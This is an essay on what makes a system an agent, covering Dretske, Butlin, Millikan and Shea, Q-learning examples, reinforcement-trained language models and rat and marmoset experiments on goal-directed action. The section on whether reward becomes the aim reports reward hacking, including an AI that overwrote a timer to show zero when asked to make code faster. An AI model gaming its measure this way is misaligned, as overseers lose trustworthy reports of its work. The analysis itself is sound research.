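Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, challenged the learning requirement. As Butlin summarises the objection, it is unclear why learning has to connect surroundings, inner state and behaviour when evolution or design could do it. A second bird might hatch with the connection between red pellets and pecking already in place, because ancestors that pecked at red food survived more often. The two birds may have the same behaviour and the same connections in their brains. In both, the connection exists because the visual state correlated with food,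 so it seems odd to say that only the bird that learned is acting.

One argument for requiring learning is that plants and simple artefacts would otherwise count as agents. Butlin finds this unsatisfying, and it does assume that plants and thermostats aren't agents, which the learning requirement is supposed to justify. He suggests that a better defence might appeal to autonomy, meaning some independence from the designers' knowledge or, more generally, from the information that shaped the system's initial form. If the edible pellets turned blue, a bird that had learned to peck at red ones could learn again, while a bird with only the inherited connection would keep pecking at red ones. Butlin admits that the requirement needs more justification than this, but grants it to Dretske for the sake of argument.

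Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that agency requires learning. An agent has to control its actions, so the mechanism behind them must be its own, and a mechanism becomes an agent's own through learning. His example is a simple program that defends against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow and then moves one step left or right, and the program blocks it by moving to the same spot. The program starts with no information about what the arrows mean. Its learning rule makes successful responses more probable, so its later moves depend more on its own history and less on its designers' choices. If the designers had set the right probabilities themselves, the program would have blocked every attack from the first round, but in Räz's terms the designers would have kept control.

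Räz accepts that people are not agents at birth. By the same standard, the gazelle calf is at best barely an agent when it first stands up. Many people will find this harder to accept than the claim that thermostats are not agents. Someone who thinks the calf is already acting will also doubt that it must learn a mechanism before the mechanism is its own.

Dennett goes further, arguing that natural selection designed human beings, so our thoughts derive their meaning from a designer just as a computer's states do. Nanay (2006) replies in *The biological plausibility of Dennett's position* that this misunderstands how natural selection works. Even if Nanay is right, the objection to Dretske survives, because it does not need selection to be a designer, only to preserve some connections because of what they correlate with. Learning lets an animal adjust to its own experience, but it does not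 follow that an animal without learning cannot act.

### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a perfect replica of a living adult that forms in a swamp by chance. Swampman walks, talks and reaches for a glass of water just as the original would. But he has not learned anything, so on Dretske's conditions he is not acting when he reaches for the glass. Accepting evolution in place of learning would not change this conclusion because Swampman also has no ancestors, as *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* notes.

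Ludwig makes a similar point without using the Swampman example. If you became convinced that someone, perhaps you yourself, had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still be comfortable explaining what that person does by their reasons. Ludwig takes this to show that ordinary explanations of action are not about a person's distant past, although he does not base his case on this intuition.

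Butlin accepts that swampman would not be an agent at first, but holds that learning systems become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do. If swampman finds that the glass contains swamp water and goes to the tap next time, his own experience helps to explain the choice. An account could instead base agency on what happens at the moment of acting, such as reasoning about what to do, and swampman would then qualify immediately. Butlin objects that such accounts have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, since neither reasons much before producing an output.

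Unlike Dretske's account, the intentional stance credits swampman with beliefs and desires, because attributing thirst to him predicts his behaviour as well as it does anyone else's, from the first minute. The disagreement is partly about what beliefs and desires are supposed to explain. Swampman's history is irrelevant if attributing them only has to predict what he will do next. But if it also has to explain how he came to be organised so that the sight of water makes him reach for it, the only explanation available is chance.

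### Millikan and Shea on use and history

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea also trace the content of a state to its history, but they count evolution as well as learning as part of that history, and they give more weight to how the system uses the state. For Millikan, beliefs and desires are biological categories, like limbs and eyes. A malformed heart is still a heart, and its purpose is still to pump blood even if it cannot. Similarly, what a state represents depends on what must be true for the mechanisms that use it to do their job in the way that selection or learning favoured.

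The bird's visual state correlates with red pellets, but also with red things in general and with food. Dretske asks which of these correlations helped to connect the state to pecking. On Millikan's approach, the state represents something edible, because that is what had to be in front of the bird for its pecking to feed it. The state is therefore in error when a red plastic pellet triggers it, even though the object is a red pellet. Some vagueness remains about what selection or learning favoured, but Millikan thinks it is limited.

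Shea's account, as Butlin presents it, is based on *stabilisation*. Natural selection and learning from feedback can both make a feature persist because of its effects, and the feature then has the function of producing those effects. But not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. A leaking gas hose may stay unmended because the fumes overcome everyone who comes to fix it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Shea therefore names particular processes that create functions rather than trying to give a general definition. He has good reason to list learning separately from selection. *Learning and Selection* (2008) argues that many learning processes are not selection processes, which is a problem for theories that trace all mental content to selection.

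On these accounts, the bird that hatched with its connection in place can represent food without having learned anything, which answers Dennett's objection as it applies to content. Swampman's states still represent nothing when he first appears. But something can have content or a function without being an agent. A heart has a function and can fail at it, as Butlin points out, though nobody thinks that it acts.

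It is also controversial whether natural selection creates any standard that a thing could fail to meet. Bauer quotes William James, who wrote in 1890 that an animal's organs are physically indifferent to whether it survives, and that survival becomes a standard only when someone treats it as one. Bauer thinks such standards do exist in nature, but he agrees that a history of selection is not enough to prove it. It takes a further argument to show that a lineage that died out failed at anything.

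### AlexNet meets the conditions

Thermostats and plants don't meet Dretske's conditions, but Butlin shows that AlexNet, the image classifier, does. After some training, a pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and the network has learned to give "panda" a high probability when that pattern occurs. It learned this because of the correlation, since training tends to preserve weights through which the pattern leads to the correct label. If the pattern had occurred with pictures of buses instead, training would have connected it to "bus".

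So AlexNet's label is an action in the same sense as the bird's peck. AlexNet's function is to classify images, as the heart's is to pump blood, but it does not seem to produce its labels in pursuit of any goal.

Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in artificial neural networks. AlexNet is artificial, but it acquired its ability to recognise pandas through training.

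Adding Dretske's account of desire does not clearly exclude AlexNet either. If a desire for food is a tendency to form connections that bring food, then AlexNet in training has a similar tendency to form connections that produce correct labels. Whether this tendency belongs to AlexNet or to the training program depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

Anyone who accepts the three conditions must therefore either count AlexNet as an agent or identify a missing condition. Butlin thinks the missing condition is that the learning must be sensitive to what an output makes possible later.

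## Does it matter whether a system learns from the consequences of what it does?

On Butlin's account, a system is an agent only if it has learned to select its outputs through a process sensitive to their *instrumental value*, meaning their worth for what they make possible later. The process must use information about which inputs follow which outputs, and it must have the function of promoting some kind of feedback, such as reward, over an *episode*, a whole run of interaction such as one game. DQN, the Atari program, meets this condition, while AlexNet meets Dretske's three conditions but not this one.

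Butlin is trying to describe minimal agency, the most basic difference between things that act and things that don't. People also make plans together, have emotions and reflect on their motives, but he doesn't think a system needs any of this to be an agent.

### What AlexNet cannot learn

Butlin's argument relies on two differences between AlexNet's training and DQN's. AlexNet gets the correct output for each picture, while DQN gets a reward. DQN's outputs also affect its later inputs, which AlexNet's don't.

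AlexNet's answers don't normally affect which pictures it sees next. Even if its training were changed so that answering "panda" always led to an easy picture and answering "bear" to a blurred one, AlexNet wouldn't learn to answer "panda" to get easy pictures. Its learning rule compares its output for each picture only with the correct label for that picture, so it can't learn to exploit an answer's effect on the next one.

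### How credit moves backwards

Most steps towards a reward aren't rewarding themselves. *Reinforcement learning*, Haas's guide for philosophers of mind, gives the example of making coffee. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't rewarding in itself, but it has a high expected value because it leads to drinking the coffee, which may be.

DQN learns such values by a method called Q-learning. Q(s, a) is its estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in state *s* and carries on from there. After each action, the program calculates the *temporal-difference error*,

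R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where *R* is the reward it has just received, *s′* is the new state, and *a′* is the action that currently looks best there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms give a new estimate of what the action was worth, and the last is the old estimate. The program then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one, by a fraction called the learning rate.

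Haas explains temporal-difference learning with a weather forecast. On Monday a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday she gives 60%. She could wait until Saturday to find out how good Monday's forecast was. With temporal-difference learning, she instead lowers Monday's forecast on Tuesday, using the newer prediction to correct the older one.

Take a learner that starts each run in state A, where it can go left or right. "Left" pays 1 and ends the run. "Right" pays 0 and leads to state B, where "press" pays 10 and ends the run. Let γ be 0.9, the learning rate 0.5, and all estimates 0 at the start. Two runs of right-then-press go like this:

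| Run | Action | Temporal-difference error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right, in A | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | Q(A, right) = 0 |
| 1 | Press, in B | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | Q(B, press) = 5 |
| 2 | Right, in A | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | Q(A, right) = 2.25 |
| 2 | Press, in B | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 | Q(B, press) = 7.5 |

"Left" can never yield a reward of more than 1, so the learner now prefers "right", although going right has never produced an immediate reward. With more runs, Q(A, right) approaches 0.9 × 10 = 9. The learner needs some luck or deliberate exploration to get this far, because after the first run Q(A, right) is still 0, and a single try of "left" would raise that action's estimate to 0.5, above the estimate for "right".

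A learner that counts only immediate reward has a γ of 0. Its estimate for "right" stays at 0 however often it goes right, while its estimate for "left" climbs towards 1, so it keeps going left. If someone places it in B, it can learn that pressing gives a reward of 10, but this doesn't change what it does in A.

A system can also become sensitive to consequences in other ways. *Monte Carlo control* plays each run to the end, records the total reward that followed each action, and averages these totals over many runs. In the example, it would record 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for "right" and 1 for "left". It doesn't record which state an action leads to, but Butlin still counts it as sensitive to consequences because where an action leads affects the totals. Programs that learn a model of their surroundings and use it to look ahead also count.

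### Functions and goals

Butlin uses the same difference in learning to distinguish having a function from having a goal. He follows Shea's account of functions. Under that account, AlexNet's connection between its "panda" pattern and the label "panda" has a function because training preserved the connection for its effect.

A goal belongs to a whole system, because only the whole system interacts with its surroundings over an episode. To have a goal, the system needs a learning process that stores information about what follows what and uses it to change the system in ways that tend to bring more reward. We can then explain a single output, such as going right in A for no reward, by what outputs like it contribute to the total reward.

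The learner can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. On its first runs it may go left every time, which is a poor choice by the standard of its goal, even though every part of it is working as it should.

Butlin uses "goal" in a modest sense that doesn't require the system to have the goal in mind, and he sets aside psychologists' distinction between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. The learner in the example needs only a table of three numbers. He leaves checking the account against biology to later work. It would count against the account if, by its criteria, most animals were not agents or most plants were.

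His account of goals also relies on reward. Sutton and Barto's *reward hypothesis* holds that all goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is true only of goals that meet certain conditions. One is that any two outcomes can be ranked or count as equally good. Someone who thinks happiness and justice can't be weighed against each other has aims that no such number captures. It is therefore doubtful that reward can model every goal an agent could have, though this isn't a problem for calling DQN an agent.

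### Bandits, planners and frozen systems

In a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses among several levers that pay out at random and has to find out which one pays best. Butlin says that programs built for such problems are generally not agents. They learn from reward and try to maximise the total, but pulling a lever doesn't change the situation they face next, so they have no such effects to exploit.

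This case is harder than Butlin allows. A good bandit program sometimes gives up some immediate reward to pull a lever it has little data on, because the result will improve its later choices. That looks like choosing an output for what it makes possible later. One could reply that the pull changes only the program's information, not the levers, but gathering information is a large part of what people do to pursue their goals, and it seems odd not to count it at all. Butlin's verdict is safer for simple bandit programs that explore by occasionally pulling a random lever.

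Planners fail to qualify as agents for a different reason. In computer science, a planner in the strict sense gets a complete model of its surroundings from the programmer and calculates the best policy. Given the two states and their payoffs, it would calculate that 0.9 × 10 is more than 1 and go right on its first run. Butlin says it is not an agent, because it has learned nothing and has little autonomy. The same goes for a robot whose programmer has given it an efficient route through one maze.

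Butlin's definition counts the Q-learner as an agent but not the planner. This is awkward, because the planner explicitly compares the consequences of its actions, while the Q-learner only looks up a number. The planner is excluded only because of the learning requirement that Butlin takes from Dretske, and Dennett's objection to that requirement applies here too. Butlin also isn't quite consistent about requiring learning, since elsewhere in the same paper he writes of "learning or selection" and "learning or reasoning".

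Engineers often train a system until it performs well and then stop updating its policy. If agents are things with the capacity to learn in the right way, this frozen system is no longer an agent, while an untrained system whose outputs are still random is already one. Butlin finds this view somewhat attractive but prefers to start from actions. On this account, an output is an action if the right sort of process produced it, so a frozen system still acts, and a new one becomes an agent only gradually.

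Suppose engineers freeze the learner after its second run and then disconnect the lever in B. It will keep going right and pressing the lever forever, even though this no longer brings a reward. On Butlin's account these are still actions, because the earlier rewards explain them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want the field to focus less on systems of this kind and more on agents that keep adapting. They think it has become too used to treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the learning can stop. They don't say that a frozen system isn't an agent, but on their view it would be a poor example to build a science of agents on.

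### A copy that behaves the same

The learner's finished policy is a short list: in A, go right; in B, press. Anyone who has the list can train a second system on it by supervised learning, with the states as inputs and the actions as correct outputs. If the training succeeds, the copy does exactly what the original does. Engineers can in principle copy any reinforcement learning system in this way, so some people conclude that reinforcement learning can't be necessary for agency.

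Butlin replies that the copy isn't an agent. It goes right in A because its training data paired A with "right", and the process that adjusted its weights didn't depend on what going right leads to. The reward in B explains the copy's behaviour only indirectly, through the origin of the data.

When two systems behave the same way, whether their histories matter depends on what we want to explain. The original goes right because going right led to more reward, whereas the copy goes right because its teacher did. If we changed the rewards before training so that "left" gave a reward of 20, but trained the copy on the old list, the original would learn to go left and the copy would learn to go right.

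However, that test depends on keeping the list fixed. If the list came from a teacher who had learned under the new payoffs, the copy would go left too, so its behaviour does depend on consequences, through the teacher. People learn a great deal this way. For instance, they cook beans as their parents did without ever getting sick from raw ones, and nobody doubts that they are acting when they cook. But those people have learned other things from consequences, and the copy has not.

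There is a similar dispute about functions in biology. *Rethinking Biological Functions* objects to explaining functions by past selection, because a new trait that helps a bacterium survive seems to have a function before any selection for it. A newly invented gadget seems to have one too. The paper describes an alternative that explains a trait's function by what the trait contributes to a goal. Anyone who accepts this alternative can't also explain goals by a history of selection for functions, and would need an account of goals based on the system as it is now.

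If we know a frozen system's policy completely, its history doesn't help us predict what it will do. But we rarely know the policy completely, so the history is useful evidence. For example, a system trained to copy another learns from a limited set of examples and may behave differently from the original in any situation outside that set. This is a good reason to care about training, but it doesn't show that a perfect copy would lack a goal.

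Some real systems fall between the original and the copy. *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* describes a method that trains a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to continue records of actions, states and rewards. The training is supervised, since the record contains the right continuation. But the data also contain information about which states and rewards followed which actions, and the network has to learn this to predict them. If another program then uses the predictions to choose actions with good consequences, the combined system looks like one of the model-based learners that Butlin accepts. His distinction therefore doesn't correspond exactly to a difference between two types of training.

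### Is "agent" just a name?

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning, thinks the field's vocabulary has misled people. Researchers were calling the products of reinforcement learning "agents" by 1995, long before anyone trained large neural networks this way, so the name wasn't based on finding planning or goals inside such networks. Turner compares this to a detective calling one of the suspects "the criminal". He recommends the neutral word "policy" until someone has evidence of how the trained system works.

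Turner is right about the convention, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, who work in reinforcement learning, give some support for this. Their field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the *Markov decision process*, which specifies the states, the actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. It has no standard model of an agent, and Q-learning is only one method an agent could use.

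This objection partly applies to Butlin, because he treats the field's way of speaking as a natural starting point and sets out to vindicate it. But he also gives an argument that doesn't depend on the field's vocabulary. Even if everyone started saying "policy", Q-learning would still pass credit back from later rewards, and AlexNet's training still wouldn't.

Turner and Butlin also mean different things by agency. Turner reserves the word "agentic" for computation such as internal planning towards a goal that the system represents. Butlin's learner with its three numbers does no such computation. Whether reinforcement learning tends to produce planning inside a large network is an empirical question. Turner leans towards thinking that it helps an already trained model use its abilities to pursue goals, but he doesn't think this follows from the name "reinforcement learning".

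### Does reward become the aim?

If DQN has a goal in Butlin's sense, the goal is more reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes a trained system but doesn't generally become what the system tries to get. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot led it to do so, probably something like "if there is rubbish in view, grab it". If the robot later understands what the button does, it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason to expect this, because training has strengthened the robot's thoughts about rubbish and none about the button.

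Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner thinks it doesn't follow that they want reward, since evolution selected for leaving descendants and yet produced people who mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that goes along with it. If a system gets reward only when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training favours a system that seeks red things just as much as it favours one that seeks reward.

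Turner proposes a test to distinguish the two. A system optimises reward if it reliably chooses to get the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. To meet this test, the robot would have to prefer a dirty floor with the button pressed to a clean floor with the button unpressed.

The argument has limits, which Turner partly acknowledges. He later restricted it to *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and need no model of the surroundings. Q-learning, by contrast, explicitly estimates future reward. In simple cases, such methods provably end up with the policy that earns the most reward, provided the learner keeps trying every action in every state. Turner replies that no real system explores like that, and that many would destroy themselves if they did.

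Turner also originally argued that a system early in training knows nothing about reward, so it can't have thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Language models are a problem for this argument because they have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since given up the argument and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise by itself.

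A commenter on his later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, recalls an AI that was told to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer to show zero. The commenter thinks the AI was pursuing the reward itself. It may equally have found an unintended way to do the task as measured, and we can't tell which from the behaviour alone.

The reward is often a poor statement of the designer's aim, too. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions tend to mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. Suppose a designer wants the learner to press the lever in B, and pays it 3 for going right as encouragement. There is also a free way back from B to A. Going right and pressing is worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. Going back and forth for ever is worth

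3 + 0.9² × 3 + 0.9⁴ × 3 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8,

so the best policy never presses the lever at all.

Turner and Butlin can both be right. For Butlin, a goal is a standard that comes from a system's history and explains why the system has the dispositions it has. Turner asks what the system would choose in a situation it hasn't met, such as being left alone with the button. Knowing that a robot's training promoted reward doesn't tell us whether it will go for the button or the rubbish. So even if we accept Butlin's account, it establishes that a system has a goal but tells us little about what the system will pursue when its circumstances change.

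### Language models after 2022

Butlin concluded in 2022 that models trained only to predict text are not agents. Their training is like AlexNet's in both respects, because the text provides the right answer and a model's guess doesn't affect the text that follows. When people later use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its input. Choosing words for what they make possible later would then be useful, but the model has had no chance to learn to do this.

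Butlin allows that a model might learn to consider which words could follow a given word, but he doesn't think this would be agency if it served only to predict the next word better. He does see one route to agency for these models, in which a chatbot that can predict how people will reply and evaluate the possible outcomes could choose its remarks by where they lead the conversation.

Developers commonly go on to train language models by reinforcement learning on single responses. The model answers a prompt, and a score for the answer serves as the reward. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, describes this as a decision problem that ends after one step. Training maximises the expected value of r(a), where *a* is the entire response. On this description, the model resembles a bandit learner, because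 its answer does not affect the next prompt.

We could also count each word as an output. Every word then changes the input for the next one, and a reward at the end gives credit to early words that made a good answer possible. Described this way, the training is sensitive to instrumental value. Whether such a model is an agent therefore depends on what we count as one output, and that choice is part of choosing a reference frame. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of Sorbonne University teaching slides, Butlin himself concluded in a 2024 paper that such a model is an agent, with the reservation that the training covers single prompts, not whole conversations.

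Training on tasks with many steps makes that choice much less important. The quantity to maximise is now

E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

the expected total of discounted rewards over an episode, and what the model does at one step affects what it sees at the next. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), a model takes a series of actions and gets a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end, for how far it has completed the task. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for coding and for the use of software tools. The model receives a goal in words, writes out some reasoning, acts, and sees the result, and only success at the end earns anything. The framework in *Agent-R1* (2025) can also reward steps along the way.

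This can teach a model to take steps that earn no reward themselves. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug. In four it starts by running the existing tests, and three of these succeed. In the other four it starts editing straight away, and one succeeds. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, so the average reward is 0.5. A simple policy-gradient method makes the actions in each attempt more or less probable depending on how far that attempt's reward was above or below the average. Running the tests first gets three adjustments of +0.5 and one of −0.5, for a total of +1, while editing straight away gets a total of −1. The model becomes more likely to run the tests first, even though running them fixes nothing, because the attempts that began that way succeeded more often. As in Monte Carlo control, the method needs no record of which action led where.

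Training like this meets Butlin's 2022 condition. His verdict still holds for models that have only learned to predict text, but it doesn't extend to models that have also had this training. This conclusion applies only to his criterion. Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that reinforcement learning turns language models into autonomous decision-makers. Their formulas specify what the training rewards, but finding out what a model has learned requires experiments on the trained model.

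These models also learn in two ways. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already learned to predict text, as it does in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026). *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this with brains, which are fundamentally organised to control a body, with prediction as a by-product. Language-model agents start with prediction, and engineers add control afterwards. When such an agent runs the tests before editing, it may do so because this led to success in training, or because the programmers whose writing it learned from do the same. Comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning would help show how much each contributes. If agency comes in degrees, as Butlin thinks it does while a system is learning, the answer could vary across a single model's behaviours.

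Not every language-model agent has had such training. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that some rely only on their prompts and on reasoning within the task. By the 2022 criterion, putting a text predictor in a loop doesn't make it an agent, however well it performs.

Butlin's 2024 criterion, as the Sorbonne slides present it, is easier for such systems to meet. It requires that a system can modify itself, in response to information about its goals, so that its outputs serve those goals better over many steps. The changes don't have to be in the weights. One of his cases is a virtual town of 25 characters, each run by a language model with a list of goals and a store of memories, which it reviews from time to time for general lessons. He counts these characters as agents, and he is surer still about Reflexion, a system that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results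 in the next one. A plain chatbot is a borderline case, and whether it qualifies depends on how systematically it learns within a conversation. Two systems with the same weights can therefore differ in whether they are agents, if one keeps notes on how its actions turned out and the other starts afresh each time.

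## How do experiments tell whether an animal acts for a goal?

On Butlin's account, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food probably counts as acting, but this doesn't explain why it presses. It may press because it expects food and wants it, which psychologists call goal-directed control. Or the sight of the lever may trigger the press because pressing it has produced food before, which they call a habit.

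### Belief and desire

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for deciding whether an action is goal-directed. The action must depend on a belief about what it causes and on a desire for that outcome. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they restate the proposal and stress that the belief and the desire must combine rationally. For example, a rat that wants pellets and believes that pressing a lever brings them should press it. It should press less if it stops wanting pellets or learns that pressing doesn't affect whether they come.

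An ordinary learning curve can't show whether an animal acts for a goal. Suppose a rat presses a lever twice a minute on Monday and twenty times a minute on Friday. It may have learned that pressing brings pellets. Or each pellet may have strengthened a direct link between seeing the lever and pressing it, which requires no record of what the press produces. Or the lever may have become attractive because it goes with food. Pigeons will peck at a light that regularly comes before grain, even if the grain would arrive anyway. All three explanations predict the same rise in pressing. To separate them, an experimenter has to change what the rat wants or what the press causes, and then see whether the pressing changes.

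### Making the food unwanted

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested whether rats would press a lever less after developing an aversion to the food it had earned them. Hungry rats learned to press the lever for one kind of food and got a second kind for free. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session. The experimenters then made every rat ill after it ate one of the foods, which gave it an aversion to that food. This was the food they had worked for in the experimental group and the free food in the control group. When the rats could press the lever again, but no food came, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

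The control group rules out the simplest explanation, which is that having been ill makes a rat press less, whatever food the lever used to deliver. Both groups had been ill, and a later test confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong. The groups differed only in which food the lever had delivered. If the rats had learned only to press when they saw the lever, without learning which food followed, that habit should have been equally strong in both groups.

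This kind of test, called outcome devaluation, has to run without reward. If the lever still delivered pellets, even a rat acting only from habit would press less after tasting a pellet it now dislikes, because the bad result would weaken the habit. Without pellets, to press less, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing brings this food and that this food is now unpleasant.

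Many experimenters add a second test with the reward restored. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats received 15 grams of sucrose pellets and then an injection on each of three days. One group was injected with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and the other with harmless salt water. The rats then had one test without pellets and another with them. The second test checks that the lithium chloride group presses less when pellets are available. Without it, experimenters couldn't rule out that rats that kept pressing in the first test still liked the pellets.

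Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2016), in *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation*, describe a common version of the experiment that uses two levers and no illness. A rat learns in separate sessions that one lever brings food pellets and the other a sugar solution. It then gets as much as it wants of one of these foods. When it is given both levers together for the first time, with no reward from either, it typically presses more on the lever for the food it hasn't just filled up on. A general loss of appetite would have reduced pressing on both levers about equally, so the rat must be pressing for a specific food.

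### Breaking the link between action and outcome

An animal can pass a devaluation test without any belief about what its action causes. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports an experiment in which a cue signalled to 48 rats that sugar solution was coming. Some rats mostly approached the cue, and others mostly went to the place where the sugar would arrive. After the experimenters paired the sugar with illness, the rats that went to the sugar's location went there less, but the rats that approached the cue kept approaching it. The sugar came regardless of what the rats did, so the drop in visits need not reflect a belief about what a visit causes, and the place may just have become less attractive. For this reason, *Actions and Habits* (2018), a book chapter on goal-directed control, has a separate belief criterion, which requires the effect of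 devaluation to depend on the relation between the action and its outcome.

Psychologists measure that relation with

ΔP = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome without it).

Suppose a rat that presses a lever in a given second has a 10% chance of getting a pellet, and pellets never come otherwise. ΔP, the chance of a pellet with a press minus the chance without one, is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. In *contingency degradation*, the experimenter adds free pellets, with a 10% chance in every second in which the rat doesn't press, so ΔP falls to 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Each press still produces a pellet as often as before, so a habit should be as strong as ever. But a rat that keeps track of what its pressing causes no longer has a reason to press. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (Griffiths, Morris and Balleine, 2014) describes an experiment in which rats pressed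 a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. When one of the foods became just as likely without its action as with it, the rats did less of that action only.

In *Controlling one's world*, Duan, Horst and colleagues (2021) ran a version with marmosets, small monkeys that touched a shape on a screen for juice. In one example, a touch brought strawberry juice with a probability of 0.1 per second, and free strawberry juice came with a probability of 0.067. If the free juice counts as what the monkey gets without touching, ΔP was 0.1 − 0.067 = 0.033. In the comparison session, a touch brought blackcurrant juice at the same rate, but the free juice was still strawberry, so ΔP for blackcurrant stayed at 0.1.

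The marmosets touched the screen less when the free juice was the same flavour as the juice they were working for, but not when it was the other flavour. If they had kept track only of how much juice they got, they should have touched the screen equally often in both sessions, because touching added equally little juice in each. Another possible explanation is that the monkeys got tired of strawberry when all their juice was strawberry. Their touching declined relatively early in the session, which fits this explanation less well but doesn't rule it out.

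Human volunteers can also report what they believe. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* (2019), Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues let 27 patients and 27 healthy people press a space bar for rewards of 25 pence. After each two-minute block, participants rated how far pressing had caused the rewards, from −100 (it always prevented them) to 100 (it always caused them). In the three blocks below, a press brought a reward with probability 0.6, and only the probability of a reward without a press changed.

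| Chance of reward without a press | ΔP | Presses per second, healthy | Presses per second, patients | Judgement, healthy | Judgement, patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 56 | 54 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 22 | 33 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 10 | 8 |

Both groups lowered their judgements as ΔP fell. But the patients pressed more than the healthy participants when ΔP was 0.3, and the link between their judgements and their pressing was weaker. Similarly, many patients say they recognise their compulsions as excessive but carry them out anyway. The result also shows why Heyes and Dickinson require the action to depend on the belief, since a person can have an accurate belief that barely affects what they do.

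The healthy participants weren't perfectly rational either. In another block, they received a reward with a probability of 0.6 if they didn't press, and never if they did. They still pressed in about a fifth of the 120 seconds, and each of these presses cost them 0.6 × 25 = 15 pence on average. Some of this pressing was probably worthwhile, because they had to press the space bar to find out what it did.

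Brain experiments suggest that the two criteria measure separate processes. Griffiths and colleagues report that damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain, makes rats worse at adjusting to devaluation but leaves them sensitive to contingency degradation. These rats still distinguish an action that brings food from one that doesn't, but they don't adjust their choices normally when the food's value changes. When Duan and colleagues temporarily shut down part of the anterior cingulate cortex in four marmosets, the monkeys touched the screen just as often whether or not they could get the same juice for free.

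### Learning what to want

A rat may need to have eaten a food while hungry before hunger makes it work harder for that food. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment in which the psychologist Bernard Balleine trained rats that weren't hungry to press a lever for a food they had never had before. He then deprived some of them of food and tested them all without reward. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. Rats in another group had already eaten the new food while hungry, and they did press more when hungry.

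A rat has to eat a food while hungry to learn that the food is worth more to it in that state, which Balleine and Dickinson call *incentive learning*. Until it has done so, its lever pressing reflects what the food was worth to it before.

The same goes for foods that get worse. A rat might stop working for sugar that has made it ill because the sugar has become a signal of illness, in which case a single bout of illness should be enough. Or illness might change how the sugar will taste, in which case the rat has to taste it again to learn this. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, review several experiments that favour the second explanation. After one bout of illness, only the rats that had tasted the sugar again pressed the lever less in a test without reward.

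The psychologist Robert Rescorla got a different result in the 1990s. His rats did less of the action that had brought the sickening food, although they hadn't tasted that food again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how close the action was to the food. In their own earlier experiments, the rats pressed a lever and then pushed open a panel to reach the food, and after the illness they pushed the panel less even without tasting the food again. Rescorla's rats didn't have to push a panel, so the lever press was their last action before reaching the food.

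Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Half of the rats received lithium chloride straight after their session with the sugar, and the other half received it six hours later, which earlier work had found was too late to put rats off the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats given it straight away did less of the second action than the others, but just as much of the first. In a further experiment, some rats tasted the sugar again before the test, and this reduced the first action too.

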